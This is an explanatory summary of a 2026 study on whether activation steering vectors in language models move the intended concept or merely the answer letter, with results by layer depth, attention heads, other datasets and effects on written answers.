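In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by keeping each vector fixed and changing what the letters meant. They used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. They built the vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and tested them in four models.

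One vector is meant to move answers from taboo to expected. In one of the new versions, A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. If the vector moves the concept, it should favour A over B. If it moves the letter, it should still favour C over A, as it did with the original meanings.

With the original letters, the two effects are identical, and steering changed the difference between the answers' log-probabilities by an average of 4.63 more than random vectors did. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the original letters remained between 3.00 and 4.13. The effect on the concepts was smaller, ranging from −0.97 to 2.18.

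Gao and colleagues also reordered the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The vectors tended to favour the corresponding label, such as Z or 3 for C, wherever it appeared on the list, though less strongly than with the original letters. Qwen's vectors were an exception and followed the concept more than the label in this test.

The layer made a large difference. The next table shows how much the gap between the two answers' probabilities changed, averaged over models, for vectors with matched lengths. The concept effect is the letter effect minus the reported difference between the two effects.

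| Depth | Effect with the original letters | Letter effect after reassignment | Concept effect after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

A researcher who tested only the original letters would choose the layer at 75% depth, where the vectors moved the letter and not the concept. At 50% depth, the score on the original letters is lower, but the vectors moved the concept about twice as much as the letter.

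Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues used gradients to find the directions in the stream that most affected the letters' logits. The part of the vector along those directions accounted for 15.4% of the vector's squared length but 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part almost eliminated the letter effect but did not make the vector follow the concept more closely.

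The letter effect depends partly on how researchers build the vector. Gao and colleagues always paired each concept with the same letter when building their main vectors, so the letter's contribution could not average out as it can when the letters vary. Vectors taken at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, had almost no letter effect.

Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention heads. They used a version of Li and colleagues' method and kept only models where it produced an average gain on validation questions with the original letters. One of the four models failed this test, so choosing heads with accurate probes was not enough for steering to work even on the original format. In the other three, the letter effect exceeded the concept effect under all five new assignments. The concept effect was positive in only two.

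The results on other tasks were mixed. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, vectors again followed the letters more than the concepts in every model except Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, okay or good, the concept effect was larger under all five assignments. But Gao and colleagues used earlier layers for that test in three of the four models. Earlier layers also favoured the concept on NormBank, so the layer rather than the task may explain the difference.

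Multiple-choice scores also did not reliably predict what steered models wrote. Gao and colleagues applied the published contrastive activation addition vectors to two Llama 2 models and had language models grade the written answers from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 points. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score a lot but did not clearly change the written answers. Only the hallucination vector increased the behaviour it targeted on both tests.
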